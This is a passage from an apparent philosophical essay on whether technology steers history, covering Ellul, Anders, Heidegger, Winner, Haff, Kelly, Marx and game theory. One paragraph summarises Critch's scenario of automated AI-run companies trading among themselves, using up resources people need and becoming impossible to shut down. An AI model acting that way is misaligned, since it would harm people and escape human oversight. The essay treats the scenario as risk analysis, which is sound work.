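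Concorde is a useful case because the United States faced the same decision as Britain and France. In 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner. Ellul held that a government could defy a technological imperative but would lose in the end. The United States does not seem to have lost much. American firms continued to dominate the airliner market, while only British Airways and Air France ever bought Concorde. Ellul could reply that supersonic travel was inefficient and that Congress merely recognised this. But the British and French governments could also see the figures, and they continued, so efficiency did not determine their decision.

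Ellul made a better argument at a conference in Santa Barbara in March 1962, which The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes. He argued that people may be able to govern a single technology while technology as a whole outgrows their control. Other participants disputed this, but it fits this case well, since Congress stopped one aircraft and air travel as a whole kept growing. No legislature has the growth of technology as a whole on its agenda, and it is not obvious what it would vote on.

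Lovasz (2023), a more recent defender, tries to strengthen Ellul's thesis in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology* by using the work of Luhmann, a German sociologist who described law, the economy and the mass media as systems that run themselves. Luhmann did not include technology among them, and he thought phrases such as "technological society" were exaggerated. Lovasz does include it, following André Reichel, who argues that technology has its own distinction, between what works and what fails, and that engineers can only "irritate" a process already under way.

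I doubt that this distinction belongs to technology alone, because whether something works depends on what somebody wants from it. A car limited to thirty kilometres an hour fails on a motorway but works well on a golf course. Lovasz is more convincing when reporting Luhmann's observation that people manage risky technologies by adding more technology, such as another layer of safety equipment at a nuclear plant. This supports what Ellul says about growth, but it does not show that engineers have no choice about what to build in the first place.

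Ellul's own conclusions are milder than his reputation suggests. In his foreword to the 1964 American edition, he rejects fatalism and says that events will go as he describes if people do not assert themselves. A general war, an act of God or a widespread decision to resist could each prove him wrong. By 1977 he was complaining that critics had taken technology's autonomy to be absolute. He compared technology to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it likes but still differs from a colony. He now wrote that changing technology's direction was possible but would take "a tremendous effort".

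He had also come to think that technical progress was running into limits. Each advance cost more than the last, and hospitals could hardly install the latest equipment before it was out of date. He expected a noticeable slowdown within thirty years and thought that computing already needed a pause. (Apple began selling one of the first successful home computers that same year.)

Ellul gives good reasons to think that nobody directs technology as a whole, and that a person or firm that refuses an efficient method will usually be worse off. He does not show that nobody could direct it, and in the end he did not claim to.

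### Anders and the bomb

The philosopher Günther Anders writes in *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II* (1980) that technology has become the subject of history and that people are now merely "co-historical". He means that people still live through events and take part in them, but what happens to them follows from what happens to technology. He gives two arguments for this, one about the factory and one about the atomic bomb.

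Anders observes that in modern industry, machines make the parts of other machines, which make further machines, until the last one makes something a person can use. People appear only at the beginning of the chain, as inventors, and at the end, as customers. Even the customers have a job, because production has to stop unless they use things up. Since they don't naturally want most of what factories can make, another industry, advertising, has to make them want it. One of the proverbs Anders invented for an imaginary country called Molussia reverses the Lord's Prayer, so that the products pray for their daily eaters.

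If the need to keep production going explains what people buy, and even what they want, then that need helps explain the direction of history. This fits the definition of a subject quite well, because a subject may have needs without having aims. But Anders weakens the argument in his own notes. In one, he says that keeping production going through consumption is the prevailing concern "at least in capitalism", which suggests that the market may be responsible rather than the machines. In another, he describes American arms manufacturers who spread false figures about Soviet weapons because they knew this would help sell their own.

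Anders bases a different argument on nuclear weapons. He thinks politics now takes place within a situation these weapons created, although politicians treat them as one issue among many. A nuclear war could end human history, and nobody can unlearn how to make the weapons, so every later government, whatever its beliefs, has to act under that threat. Anders therefore calls the present age final, because it will either continue for good or end in catastrophe, and no other age can follow it.

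Anders thinks this is so dangerous because human abilities are mismatched. People can make far more than they can imagine, and they can imagine more than they can feel. Readers of Anders call this mismatch the Promethean gap. Dawsey (2026) quotes a passage from 1956 in which Anders says that people can bomb hundreds of thousands but "cannot sufficiently mourn them". A person can grieve for one neighbour, and perhaps for ten, but grief does not grow in proportion to the number of dead. Political Theology Network's *Promethean Speculations* reports that Anders described humanity at the height of its power as both a titan and a dwarf.

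Anders looked for this gap in real people. From 1959 he exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, the pilot who had flown ahead to check the weather over Hiroshima and had later been in and out of psychiatric hospitals. Anders thought Eatherly was trying to feel what he had helped to do, though later writers have questioned how much of Eatherly's trouble came from guilt. Psychologists have since found something similar on a small scale. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much money to a hungry girl whose name and photograph they were shown as to a charity appeal that gave figures on millions of hungry people.

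The gap seems real, but people can act sensibly about things they cannot imagine. Nobody can picture seventy thousand nuclear warheads, roughly the number in the world in 1986, yet negotiators and presidents agreed on cuts, and about twelve thousand remain. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart around 1990. Anders would answer, correctly, that the knowledge of how to build them remains. That means people cannot return to the world before 1945, but it does not show that they are unable to steer events now.

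It is also unclear why a permanent danger should count as history's subject. Everyone in a mountain village may plan around avalanches, but the village's history is still about the villagers. To make technology the subject, Anders needs his further claim that people must make whatever they can make and must use whatever they have made. The hydrogen bomb looks like an exception, because no country has dropped one on an enemy since the first test in 1952. Anders replied that a country that owns the bomb already uses it as a threat. That is a fair description of deterrence, but it defines "use" so broadly that hardly anything could count against his rule.

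Anders was more candid about Vietnam. He had campaigned against the war, which he saw as killing by machine, and had not expected the side with fewer machines to win. In a footnote he admits that Vietnam's victory contradicts his conviction that technology had already triumphed. He adds, correctly, that the United States could shrug off its defeat, while Vietnam had still not recovered in 1978. But the outcome still depended on what Vietnamese and American people were willing to bear, which no comparison of their equipment would have predicted.

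Anders did not act as if people were powerless. He says almost 25 years passed between his two volumes because he was too busy campaigning, first against nuclear weapons and then against the war. He opens the second volume with the hope that if people interpret how the world is changing, they can keep it from changing without them.

### Heidegger on technology as a way of seeing

Anders's former teacher, Heidegger (1977), argues in *The Question Concerning Technology*, the English version of a 1953 lecture, that modern technology is a way in which the world shows itself to people, and that this comes before any decision to build or use a machine. He grants that the ordinary view of technology as a human activity and a means to human ends is correct, but thinks it misses what is distinctive about modern technology.

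Heidegger's best-known example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined the banks and left the river as it was, but to the engineers of a hydroelectric plant, the river appears as a supply of water pressure. Heidegger calls things seen this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock held ready to be ordered. In the same way, a forest appears as a quantity of timber, and people appear as human resources.

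The argument is that people can use a thing as a means only if it first appears to them as usable, and that they do not choose how the world appears to them. An engineer surveying a river, for example, is already looking for water pressure. *The Question Concerning Technology* therefore calls modern technology "no merely human doing". Heidegger adds that the urge to master technology grows stronger as technology threatens to slip out of control. But if technology is more than a means, better management will not solve the problem, because management comes from the same way of seeing the world.

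No individual chooses an outlook from scratch, but people together may have some say over it. In the eighteenth century, German states wanted a steady income from timber, so officials wrote the tables and taught the method that led foresters to see a wood as so many cubic metres. A follower of Heidegger would say that those officials must already have seen the forest as stock. Perhaps they did, but that raises the same question about an earlier generation, and nothing in the example suggests that the outlook came from anything other than people.

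The word "merely" also matters, because it implies that people have some part in what happens. Heidegger says in the same lecture that the modern outlook is never a fate that compels, and he hoped that art might show people things in another way. He was gloomier in 1966, when he told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that only a god could still save us. His argument is best read as explaining why people who could direct technology may see no reason to. For example, a minister who sees a valley only as a site for a reservoir will not feel that anything is out of control as the reservoir fills.

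### Winner's sleepwalkers

Winner, who knew Ellul's work well, wanted a version of the argument that did not turn technology into a mysterious force. Political scientists usually ask who governs, but Winner preferred to ask "What governs?", according to The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*. He was asking whether certain requirements determine how an advanced society runs, regardless of the character of the people in office. This is close to applying the replacement test to leaders. If a new minister of transport inherits the same roads and traffic, those conditions determine much of the minister's programme.

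Part of the case is Winner's technological imperative, under which a society that wants a technology must also supply "the entire set of means to the means". The Society Pages illustrates this with electricity, which needs generators, power lines and lamps, as well as companies and officials to keep them working together. Since each part needs the others, the requirements spread, and by the time people notice them they seem unavoidable.

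This imperative is conditional. A country needs power lines if it wants electric light in every house, and it could in principle decide that it does not want this, though nobody expects that to happen. The argument shows that a society cannot choose a large technology and refuse what comes with it, which makes changing course difficult.

Winner's idea of "reverse adaptation" explains why people may stop wanting to change course. As Mars Hill Audio describes it, people adjust their ends to suit the means they happen to have. Ellul had already described an example, which he took from the historian Sigfried Giedion. Early bread-making machines did badly because dough is alive and rises at its own pace. Manufacturers changed the bread to suit the machines, and mechanical baking succeeded when the public's taste changed too.

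In a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner tells a similar story about tomatoes. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes in a single pass but handled them roughly, so plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty varieties. The machines were expensive and suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, while the total crop increased. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. Researchers and large growers each did what made sense to them, and the same people kept benefiting.

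Large organisations can also adapt in reverse, choosing ends to suit the means they already have. Winner describes how officials may look for a new "mission" to match the abilities of a technical system whose original purpose has run out. NASA was in this position after the Moon landings, with rockets, launch sites and thousands of engineers, but no equally clear reason to use them.

Winner's point is open to the objection that people adjust their goals to their means all the time, often sensibly. Someone who gets a phone with a good camera may take up photography and be glad of it. Winner's point is harder to dismiss when the standard of success changes along with the goal. If growers judge a tomato by how well it survives the harvester, a tasteless tomato is a good one, and their accounts will not show that anything has gone wrong. People then fail the correction test without having lost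 any power, because they no longer see a mistake to correct.

People directed events in the tomato case, however. The university decided what to research, and large growers decided what to buy. Farm workers recognized this and sued the university in 1979.

Winner observes that the unforeseen effects that carry a society into what he calls "drift" are not exactly unintended. The people who launch a new technology rarely mean to cause harm, but they rarely plan to prevent it either. This puts the responsibility back on people. In *Autonomous Technology* he reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* the same way. Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and runs out of the room as soon as it opens its eyes. For Winner, the disaster comes less from making the creature than from abandoning it with no thought for how it would live among people.

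Winner later called the general condition technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. He writes that people "willingly sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of human existence". Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism* explains that people ask how a new device works and what they can do with it, but ignore how it will change what they do. For example, a driver who passes a friend on the pavement can wave but can't easily stop to talk, an effect people didn't consider when they bought cars.

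Winner blames this sleepwalking on two beliefs in particular. The first is that technology is neutral, so people see nothing to discuss until someone misuses it. The second is that its course is fixed, so they see no point in discussing it. He rejects both, and his diagnosis is more hopeful than Ellul's because people can wake from sleepwalking.

Being aware of technology's effects may not be enough, though. Ellul would say that the town that loses its shoppers by keeping its narrow high street understands what is happening but has no choice. Winner answers that people should treat a new technology much as they treat a new law and debate it in public before it takes hold. If competitors make a rule together, they don't have to fear that the others will ignore it. This works best where one legislature has authority over all of them, which is seldom true of weapons or anything else countries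 compete over.

For technologies already in place he proposed "epistemological luddism", whose modernist roots Alfred Nordmann has traced. The original Luddites broke machines to protect their livelihoods. Winner suggested that people disconnect a system for a while in order to learn what it has been doing to them and which parts of it they actually want back. (Whether being able to disconnect it also amounts to control is a separate matter.)

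The Netherlands once came close to trying this with cars. During the oil embargo of 1973, the government banned most driving on Sundays for about two months, and people cycled, skated and had picnics on the motorways. Dutch towns went on to build the cycle paths they are now famous for. It is hard to say how much the ban contributed, because parents were already campaigning against the number of children killed by drivers.

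## Can a system with no mind be an agent?

Ellul and Winner wrote mostly about how technology affects society. Peter Haff, a physicist who became a professor of geology and civil engineering at Duke University, studied technology much as he might study an ocean, and concluded that people are among its parts. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) defines the technosphere as the interlinked network of the world's humans and technological artefacts. It is broader than the technological system and includes farm soils, domestic animals, works of art, political parties, armies and most living people.

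The name puts technology alongside the atmosphere, the hydrosphere (the Earth's water) and the biosphere, which also span the planet, use energy and have interacting parts. In a public discussion of the idea in Berlin, Haff told the German media philosopher Erich Hörl that a person is like a molecule in a wave. He said people have some authority over what is near them, but at the large scale "the system runs itself". He also says the system has agency, although he doesn't think it has a mind.

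### Haff's six rules

In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) describes the relation between people and the technosphere in six rules. Under the rule of inaccessibility, large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence their human parts. A banking system, for example, affects a clerk only through things of roughly her own size, such as a manager, a screen or a payslip. Under the rule of impotence, most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. A customer who closes an account in protest does not change what the bank lends to. In *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, Ribeiro Mendes (2021) notes some exceptions to this rule, such as saboteurs who black out part of a country by damaging its grid.

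Haff's rule of control is that a person cannot control a technological system with more possible behaviours than the person has. His rule of reciprocity is that people can interact directly only with systems of their own size. A driver can steer a car, but nobody can take hold of a single transistor on a chip, or of the whole road network. Haff thinks people overlook this and wrongly conclude that because they can control cars and phones, they also control the large systems behind them.

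The remaining rules describe an exchange between people and the technosphere. Under the rule of performance, most people must do at least some things that support the technosphere's metabolism, the flow of energy and materials that keeps it going. Driving a lorry for a living does this, and so does paying an electricity bill. Haff wrote that people who are homeless or too ill to work are "broken parts" from the technosphere's point of view. Under the rule of provision, the technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and function, because a driver who cannot get food or sleep cannot keep making deliveries. The two rules reinforce each other because people work to get things they want, and making and maintaining those things takes more energy and more work.

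A speaker in Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* defends this view, arguing that "we work for infrastructure as much as infrastructure works for us". The speaker points out that everyone is born into a world full of infrastructure and begins supporting it without agreeing to. When part of a power grid fails, automatic switches and repair crews restore it at once, as if the grid were defending itself.

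Much of Haff's case rests on differences of scale, an approach he borrows from statistical physics. A physicist can describe motorway traffic by the number of cars per kilometre and ignore the individual drivers. This works well for predicting a traffic jam but less well for explaining why a road has a speed limit, because drivers and residents, unlike molecules in a wave, can form associations, hire lawyers and lobby a minister. Haff's rules allow for this only through the qualifier "most humans".

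### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A mathematical argument supports the rule of control. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby (1956) set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The law limits what a controller with few possible responses can achieve. "Variety" means the number of different states something can be in.

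Suppose a waterworks can develop 12 different faults, and the operator has three buttons. If the operator always presses the same button, each fault leads to a different result. Each button can therefore produce clean water for at most one fault, so three buttons can produce it for at most three. The same limit applies to any other result, so the 12 faults must lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different results, however well the operator chooses. To get clean water whatever the fault, the operator needs at least 12 buttons.

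An online summary of the chapter, *Ashby Ch 11*, gives the general form. With r disturbances and c responses, there are at least r/c outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For the waterworks, in logarithms to base 2, this is about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, and two yes-or-no distinctions make four outcomes.

Haff reasons that the technosphere has more ways of behaving than any human controllers know about or could regulate, and he therefore calls it effectively autonomous. Ashby's law does not fully support that conclusion. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a more exact version of the formula, which also subtracts a constant for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without responding to each one. If the waterworks has a storage tank that makes each fault indistinguishable from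 one other, the operator has only six different problems, and three buttons might reduce them to two results. The same page describes a bacterium that has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, but still finds food and escapes poisons in surroundings far more complicated than it is.

A controller also only has to respond to differences that matter for its goal. A government that wants to get lead out of petrol can regulate a few dozen refineries without knowing where anyone drives. Governments also have much more variety than one person, because they have thousands of inspectors and computers. Haff's rule is almost certainly true of a single person, but hardly anyone on the human-centred side thinks that one person controls the world's machines.

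Haff has a better argument about design. In a passage that Ribeiro Mendes quotes, he writes that the technosphere "is not a giant version of a navy ship". A captain can command a ship with thousands of moving parts because engineers and instructors have arranged it so that a few orders are enough. Nobody has arranged the whole technosphere that way, though people have done so for some of its parts, such as air traffic, usually after accidents showed the need.

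### The rule of agency

Haff later added a rule of agency, under which every system has an intrinsic purpose, to ensure its own survival. He says this requires neither consciousness nor intention. In *3.3 Regulative and constitutive rules*, Haff (2018) explains that rules of this kind state what a system and its parts must do for organised behaviour to continue, without giving the reasons they do it. They apply in the same way to people and shirt buttons. Haff adds that they would still apply if networks of artificial intelligence became a major part of the technosphere.

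In *4.1 What is a part?*, Haff (2018) defends his claim about the technosphere's purpose by replying to a reader that it is acting "as if it were trying to survive", because otherwise it would not exist for us to discuss. It has no foresight and no inherited plan like the one in an organism's DNA, so Haff thinks its default strategy is to take energy whenever it can. He also argues that when energy is abundant, such a system has more ways to increase its energy use than to hold it steady.

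Haff builds the conclusion into his definition of a system, which is a set of things that use up energy together in a way that tends to keep their joint behaviour going. Anything that counts as a system therefore has a tendency to persist. A candle flame seems to qualify. Its heat melts the wax, the wax climbs the wick and burns, and the burning makes more heat. But the flame burns just as fast when it has a millimetre of wax left as when it has ten centimetres. If its tendency to persist is a purpose, it is very different from the purpose of someone who saves for old age.

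Haff would probably accept the comparison, since he wants rules that cover cows, cars and computers. But then the rule cannot support the stronger claims he sometimes makes, such as when he told Hörl that the technosphere does "whatever is in its own best interests". He also warns that constantly rising energy use will bring harmful side effects, such as new pathogens and climate change, faster than people can adapt, until the technosphere falls apart. A system that acted in its own interests would presumably slow down before that happened.

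### Kelly's technium

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the global network of technologies the "technium". In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he says it has wants of its own. He means tendencies, not conscious wishes, much as a gardener might say a plant wants light.

*Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, a post on Kelly's blog The Technium, gives four reasons for thinking the technium is autonomous. Two resemble arguments by Hughes and Ellul: large systems gather momentum, and inventions create a need for further inventions, as mobile phones did for chargers and apps. Kelly also points out that engineers deliberately build machines that act by themselves, such as missiles that steer themselves, but this is evidence only that some machines are autonomous, not that the technium is.

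Kelly relies most on self-organisation, in which order arises among many parts without anyone arranging it. A colony of thirty thousand honeybees can choose a new home, although no single bee could do this and the queen gives no orders. He thinks technologies form stable patterns in a similar way once enough of them depend on one another.

Part of his evidence is that societies rarely lose a technology that works. He names a few exceptions, including Greek fire, a Byzantine weapon that burned on water, and a geared astronomical calculator from ancient Greece that had no equal until the clocks of the eighteenth century. To explain why such losses are rare, he retells a fable by the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers. One builds each watch from a thousand loose parts, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever a customer telephones. The other makes stable groups of ten parts and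 then joins the groups, so an interruption loses him little work, and he finishes watches thousands of times as fast. Technologies also consist of stable smaller units, which survive when a larger project fails.

This is a good explanation of why knowledge accumulates, but people also keep working technologies because they find them useful and write down how to make them. Someone who believed that people make history would expect losses to be just as rare. (The count may also be too low, since nobody can list the techniques that vanished without a trace.)

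Kelly's other evidence is a computer simulation by the economist Brian Arthur, in which simple logic circuits combine at random into more complicated ones. Kelly reports that stable patterns appear again and again, whichever combinations come first. But the circuits organised themselves towards goals that people had chosen. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak, who published an account of the simulation in 2006, gave the program a list of tasks, such as adding two numbers, and it kept the circuits that came closer to performing one. When they left the easier tasks off the list, the program did not find the most complicated circuits.

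### Capital as the subject of history

Marxists have proposed capital as the agent instead. In *Capital* (1867), Marx describes a merchant who buys cotton for £100, sells it for £110 and puts the £110 into more cotton. Each time the money turns into goods and back into money, there is more of it. Marx wrote that value becomes an "automatic subject" in this process. He called the capitalist "capital personified", because capitalists who spend their profits on themselves soon fall behind those who reinvest them, much as Althusser's generous mill owner lost his mill.

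In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), the historian Moishe Postone argued that Marx saw capital as the subject of history. Many earlier Marxists had given that role to the working class, now or in the future, and Althusser had said that history had no subject. Hegel's spirit develops through history and comes to understand itself. In Postone's reading, capital also develops by its own logic, but it never understands anything. People create it through their own work, and it then governs how they work. He thought the aim should be to abolish this subject rather than put the workers in its place.

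Postone compared the process to a treadmill. Marx estimated that power looms roughly halved the work needed to turn yarn into cloth. The first mill owner to install them can make twice as much cloth in an hour and sell it at nearly the old price. Once every mill has them, the price falls, and an hour of weaving brings in about what it did before. But nobody can return to the hand loom, because an hour's work on it now earns only half as much. Owners then need the next improvement. Output per hour keeps rising even if every mill owner wants only to stay in business.

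On this view, people who say technology drives history have mistaken the means for the cause. In *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, Pieper (2024) asks whether globalised technology is mainly a strategy of human beings towards nature or a strategy of some people over others. Haff's wave carries everyone, whereas Marx's process benefits its owners, even though they cannot stop it either.

To tell whether capital or technology drives history, we need cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes, such as antibiotics. In 2018 American regulators approved plazomicin, a new drug for urinary infections that resist older drugs. It worked, and hospitals needed something like it. But doctors sensibly hold new antibiotics in reserve, so hospitals bought very little, and its developer, Achaogen, went bankrupt within a year. If technology spread because it works, Achaogen should have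 done well. Other antibiotic makers have since failed or left the field, as we would expect if profit decides what firms develop.

The two accounts also differ on energy. Haff expects the technosphere to use ever more energy, whereas capital needs only growing returns, from whatever source. Britain used about a quarter less energy in 2023 than in 2000, while its economy grew by more than a third. This favours the capital account, but only slightly, because some of the factories that left Britain now burn fuel in China, and the world still uses more energy almost every year.

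The Soviet Union ought to be the best test, since it abolished private capital and kept the machines. It built dams, steelworks and nuclear power stations that an American engineer would have recognised, but it made far fewer cars and telephones. Technology seems to explain the similarities, and the lack of consumer markets seems to explain why there were fewer cars and telephones. Postone thought that the Soviet Union had changed who owned industry but still organised society around labour and accumulation, so it was a variety of the same system. He may be right, but then there is no modern industrial country left to compare with capitalism. The Soviet government also had a reason to copy American technology that had little to do with profit or efficiency, because the United States was arming against it.

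### A race that nobody wants

Competition can push everyone in a direction none of them wants. Suppose two firms are developing the same product, and each can either hold back until it has tested the product properly or race to sell it first. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each firm, with firm A's figure first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
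| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Each firm wants only a higher payoff for itself, but the payoffs fit together in a way that leads the whole industry to sell untested products. An observer who saw only the result might think the industry was determined to do so. A system can therefore move in a particular direction without having a goal. This can also happen without new technology. American cigarette companies used to spend heavily on television advertising, largely to win smokers from one another. When Congress banned the advertisements from 1971, the companies saved money and their profits rose.

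Rules can change the result in the same way for the two firms. If a regulator fines any firm that races by more than 1, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. The firms may also hold back without a regulator if they expect to meet again. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and from then on always races. Let p be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Holding back is worth 3/(1 − p) in total, and racing now is worth 4 + 2p/(1 − p), so holding back is at least as good when p is one half or more. This works only if each firm can see what the other has done, which is often the hardest part of an arms agreement.

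The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. He describes what he calls robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue whichever agents fill the roles in them. In one of his stories, companies hand more and more of their decisions to AI because those that do so grow faster. They come to trade mainly with one another, making materials and machines for other automated companies. Eventually they use up things that people need to live, such as clean water, and by then people depend on them too much to shut them down. Critch tells the story once with AI replacing managers first and once with engineers first, and it ends the same way. (Later writers call this sort of slow loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.)

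Critch argues that making each AI system obey its owner would not prevent this, because the owners are competing too. In terms of the replacement test, a different chief executive would make little difference. The race game partly supports him. If we replace both firms with others that want the highest number for themselves, nothing changes. But the process does depend on what the agents want. If each firm cared as much about the other's result as about its own, holding back would be better whatever the other did, since their results would total 6 rather than 5 if the other held back, and 5 rather than 4 if it raced.

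This result is robust because a considerate firm facing an ordinary rival gets a payoff of 1 while the rival gets 4. After a few such rounds, the considerate firm's investors will leave or replace its managers. Competition selects agents who will race, much as Marx thought it selected capitalists who reinvest. The selection is weaker where losing does less harm, so a firm with patient owners or a secure monopoly can hold back for years.

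### Corporations, markets and the technosphere

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a test of these claims in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an agent needs representations of how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves among some cylinders and, when it detects one lying on its side, sets it upright. The robot meets all three conditions in a modest way, and none of them requires consciousness. So List and Pettit would not deny that the technosphere is an agent merely because it has no mind.

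A corporation can pass this test easily. Its accounts and market research describe its situation, and it has targets and procedures for using that information to pursue them. It can even hold a view that most of its directors reject. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if demand will last and the loan is affordable. The first believes both. The second expects demand to last but thinks the loan is too expensive. The third thinks the loan is affordable but expects demand to fall. A majority therefore accepts each condition, although two of the three directors are against building. If the company's rule is to vote on the conditions and follow the result, it will build the factory. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group agent's attitudes are not simply a tally of its members' attitudes.

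It is less clear whether a market is an agent. If frost kills coffee plants in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and people who have never heard about the frost drink more tea. The price arguably represents the shortage, but it is hard to find a goal that the market has. Agents with goals usually try another way when the first one fails. For example, a company that cannot get a permit in one town applies in the next. If a government bans the coffee trade, smugglers will probably appear. Each smuggler's desire for money fully explains the smuggling, so although the market seems to be trying another way, we don't need to suppose that it wants coffee to reach its drinkers.

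The technosphere is an even weaker candidate for agency. It contains a huge number of representations, including maps, sensors and climate models, but nothing combines them into a single view that guides its actions. A climate ministry and an oil company, both parts of it, plan for different futures. Much of what Haff cites as evidence of its drive to survive also has a local explanation. Repair crews restore the power grid because it is their job and because their employer loses money during an outage.

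The technosphere's failure to act on the evidence about climate change may not be enough to show that it isn't an agent, since plenty of people read the warning on a packet of cigarettes and smoke anyway. But smokers also do many other things that make sense only if they have goals, such as applying for jobs and hiding the cigarettes from their children. We have no such evidence for the technosphere as a whole.

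Haff suggests a compromise with the technosphere in which people support rising energy use and the technosphere, in return, accepts that the energy will go to useful sectors such as medicine or removing carbon from the air. But a compromise needs another party that can consider an offer and keep its side, and the technosphere, unlike energy companies and governments, can do neither.

The technosphere fails this test but could still be the subject of history, since a subject can have needs without having aims. The same is true of capital, which Marx called an "automatic subject", not an "automatic agent". Because both fail the test, though, neither can be treated as an opponent with a plan.

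### Donges and colleagues against Haff

If governments and companies are group agents, they may be able to direct technology even though individuals cannot. Donges, Lucht and colleagues, most of them climate and Earth system scientists, make this argument against Haff in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017). They agree with him that technology constrains people, for example when past investment in fossil fuels slows the change to renewable energy, but they call his position extreme.

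Their main complaint is that Haff compares single people with enormous technological systems and leaves out the social structures between them, such as states and international institutions. Individuals influence these social structures, which can govern technological ones such as the internet and the energy system. The critics call the social structures' influence "macro-agency". It arises from many people's actions and is not a separate will, and an organisation's own rules and history limit it more than they would limit a person. Their examples are Germany's decision to give up nuclear power and the worldwide ban on CFCs, the refrigerator and aerosol gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

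Donges and colleagues also object that people reflect on their situation and change what they do, while nothing in Haff's theory depends on this. Unlike a theory about the atmosphere, a theory about society can change what it describes. If enough ministers read Haff and became alarmed by rising energy use, they might pass laws that proved his forecast wrong.

Haff replies briefly to the criticism that his view is incompatible with sustainable development founded on humanitarian principles. He says that only a detached view of physical necessity can show how far such principles can reach and which goals are achievable. He is right that a theory is not false just because it would make the United Nations' development goals futile. But his reply does not address the examples or the argument about reflection.

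After governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs, manufacturers filled refrigerators with other gases and went on selling them. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and its electricity supply continued. In both cases people replaced one component with another, and the technosphere continued to get its energy. Haff never denied that this was possible. *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere* quotes him as saying that people can influence the technosphere, but that it will tend to resist attempts to compromise its function. A harder test would be a cut in the world's total energy use, which governments have never agreed to make.

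Still, the CFC ban does well on the correction test. Chemists noticed the danger, governments changed what factories made, and the ozone layer is recovering. Haff could describe this as the technosphere adjusting itself, since chemists, governments and factories are all parts of it. But then the rule of control would be true by definition, because anything people did would be the technosphere's own behaviour and so could not count as controlling it.

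Jürgen Renn, a historian of science who has also written with Haff, takes a position between the two in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*. He accepts that the technosphere organises itself and that most people have little influence over it. But he thinks its structures can change gradually or break down, and that people can help shape what replaces them. He prefers the word "ergosphere", from the Greek for work, because it keeps human labour in view. He also warns against "subject swapping", the old habit of assigning human agency to some greater power, such as Fate or Mother Earth, and then relying on that power even when it demands sacrifices.

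At the end of his 2023 article, Haff tells people to give up the idea of controlling the technosphere. He does not quite ask them to rely on it, because he also tells them to "strategize novel reconfigurations" of the whole human and technological enterprise so that people can prosper in the long run. He does not say who should do this, but by his own rules it would have to be something much larger than a person, with the foresight that he says the technosphere lacks.

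## Does the historical record show technology following its own course?

In 1967, Heilbroner looked for historical evidence that technology follows its own course, starting from Marx's remark about the hand-mill and the steam-mill. Technological determinism claims that inventions come in a set order and that they shape society. The historical record supports the first claim fairly well and the second much less.

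### Heilbroner's mills

Heilbroner believed that productive technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society has to master steam before it can build hydroelectric plants, and it needs electricity before it can have nuclear power. As evidence, he pointed out that several people often make the same invention at about the same time, and that technology rarely leaps ahead; nobody was trying to get power from the atom in 1700, for example. He also thought that scientists could predict roughly what would be possible in twenty-five or fifty years.

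That last claim has since been fairly tested. Also in 1967, the forecasters Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. The list correctly predicted pocket telephones but also included artificial moons to light cities at night, which did not appear. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and judged that somewhat fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, though in computing and communications the figure was about 80%.

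Heilbroner's explanation of the order is stronger than his evidence for it. Inventors can use only the knowledge and materials of their time. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in the first century, but an engine that could run a mill needed large, accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt struggled for years to get one that fitted its piston. (The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem in the 1770s with a machine for boring cannon.)

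Even when some inventions must come before others, the order can still vary a good deal. Suppose telescopes require lenses, steam engines require accurate cylinders, and nothing else constrains the order. Of the 24 possible orders for these four inventions, six meet both requirements. Real societies have also acquired technologies in different orders. The Maya wrote numbers with a zero and built long, straight, paved roads, but never put carts on them. The Mesopotamians had carts about three thousand years before they had any sign for zero.

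Marx's own example weakens the claim about society. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine* (1984), cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because it was easier to make peasants pay at a central watermill.

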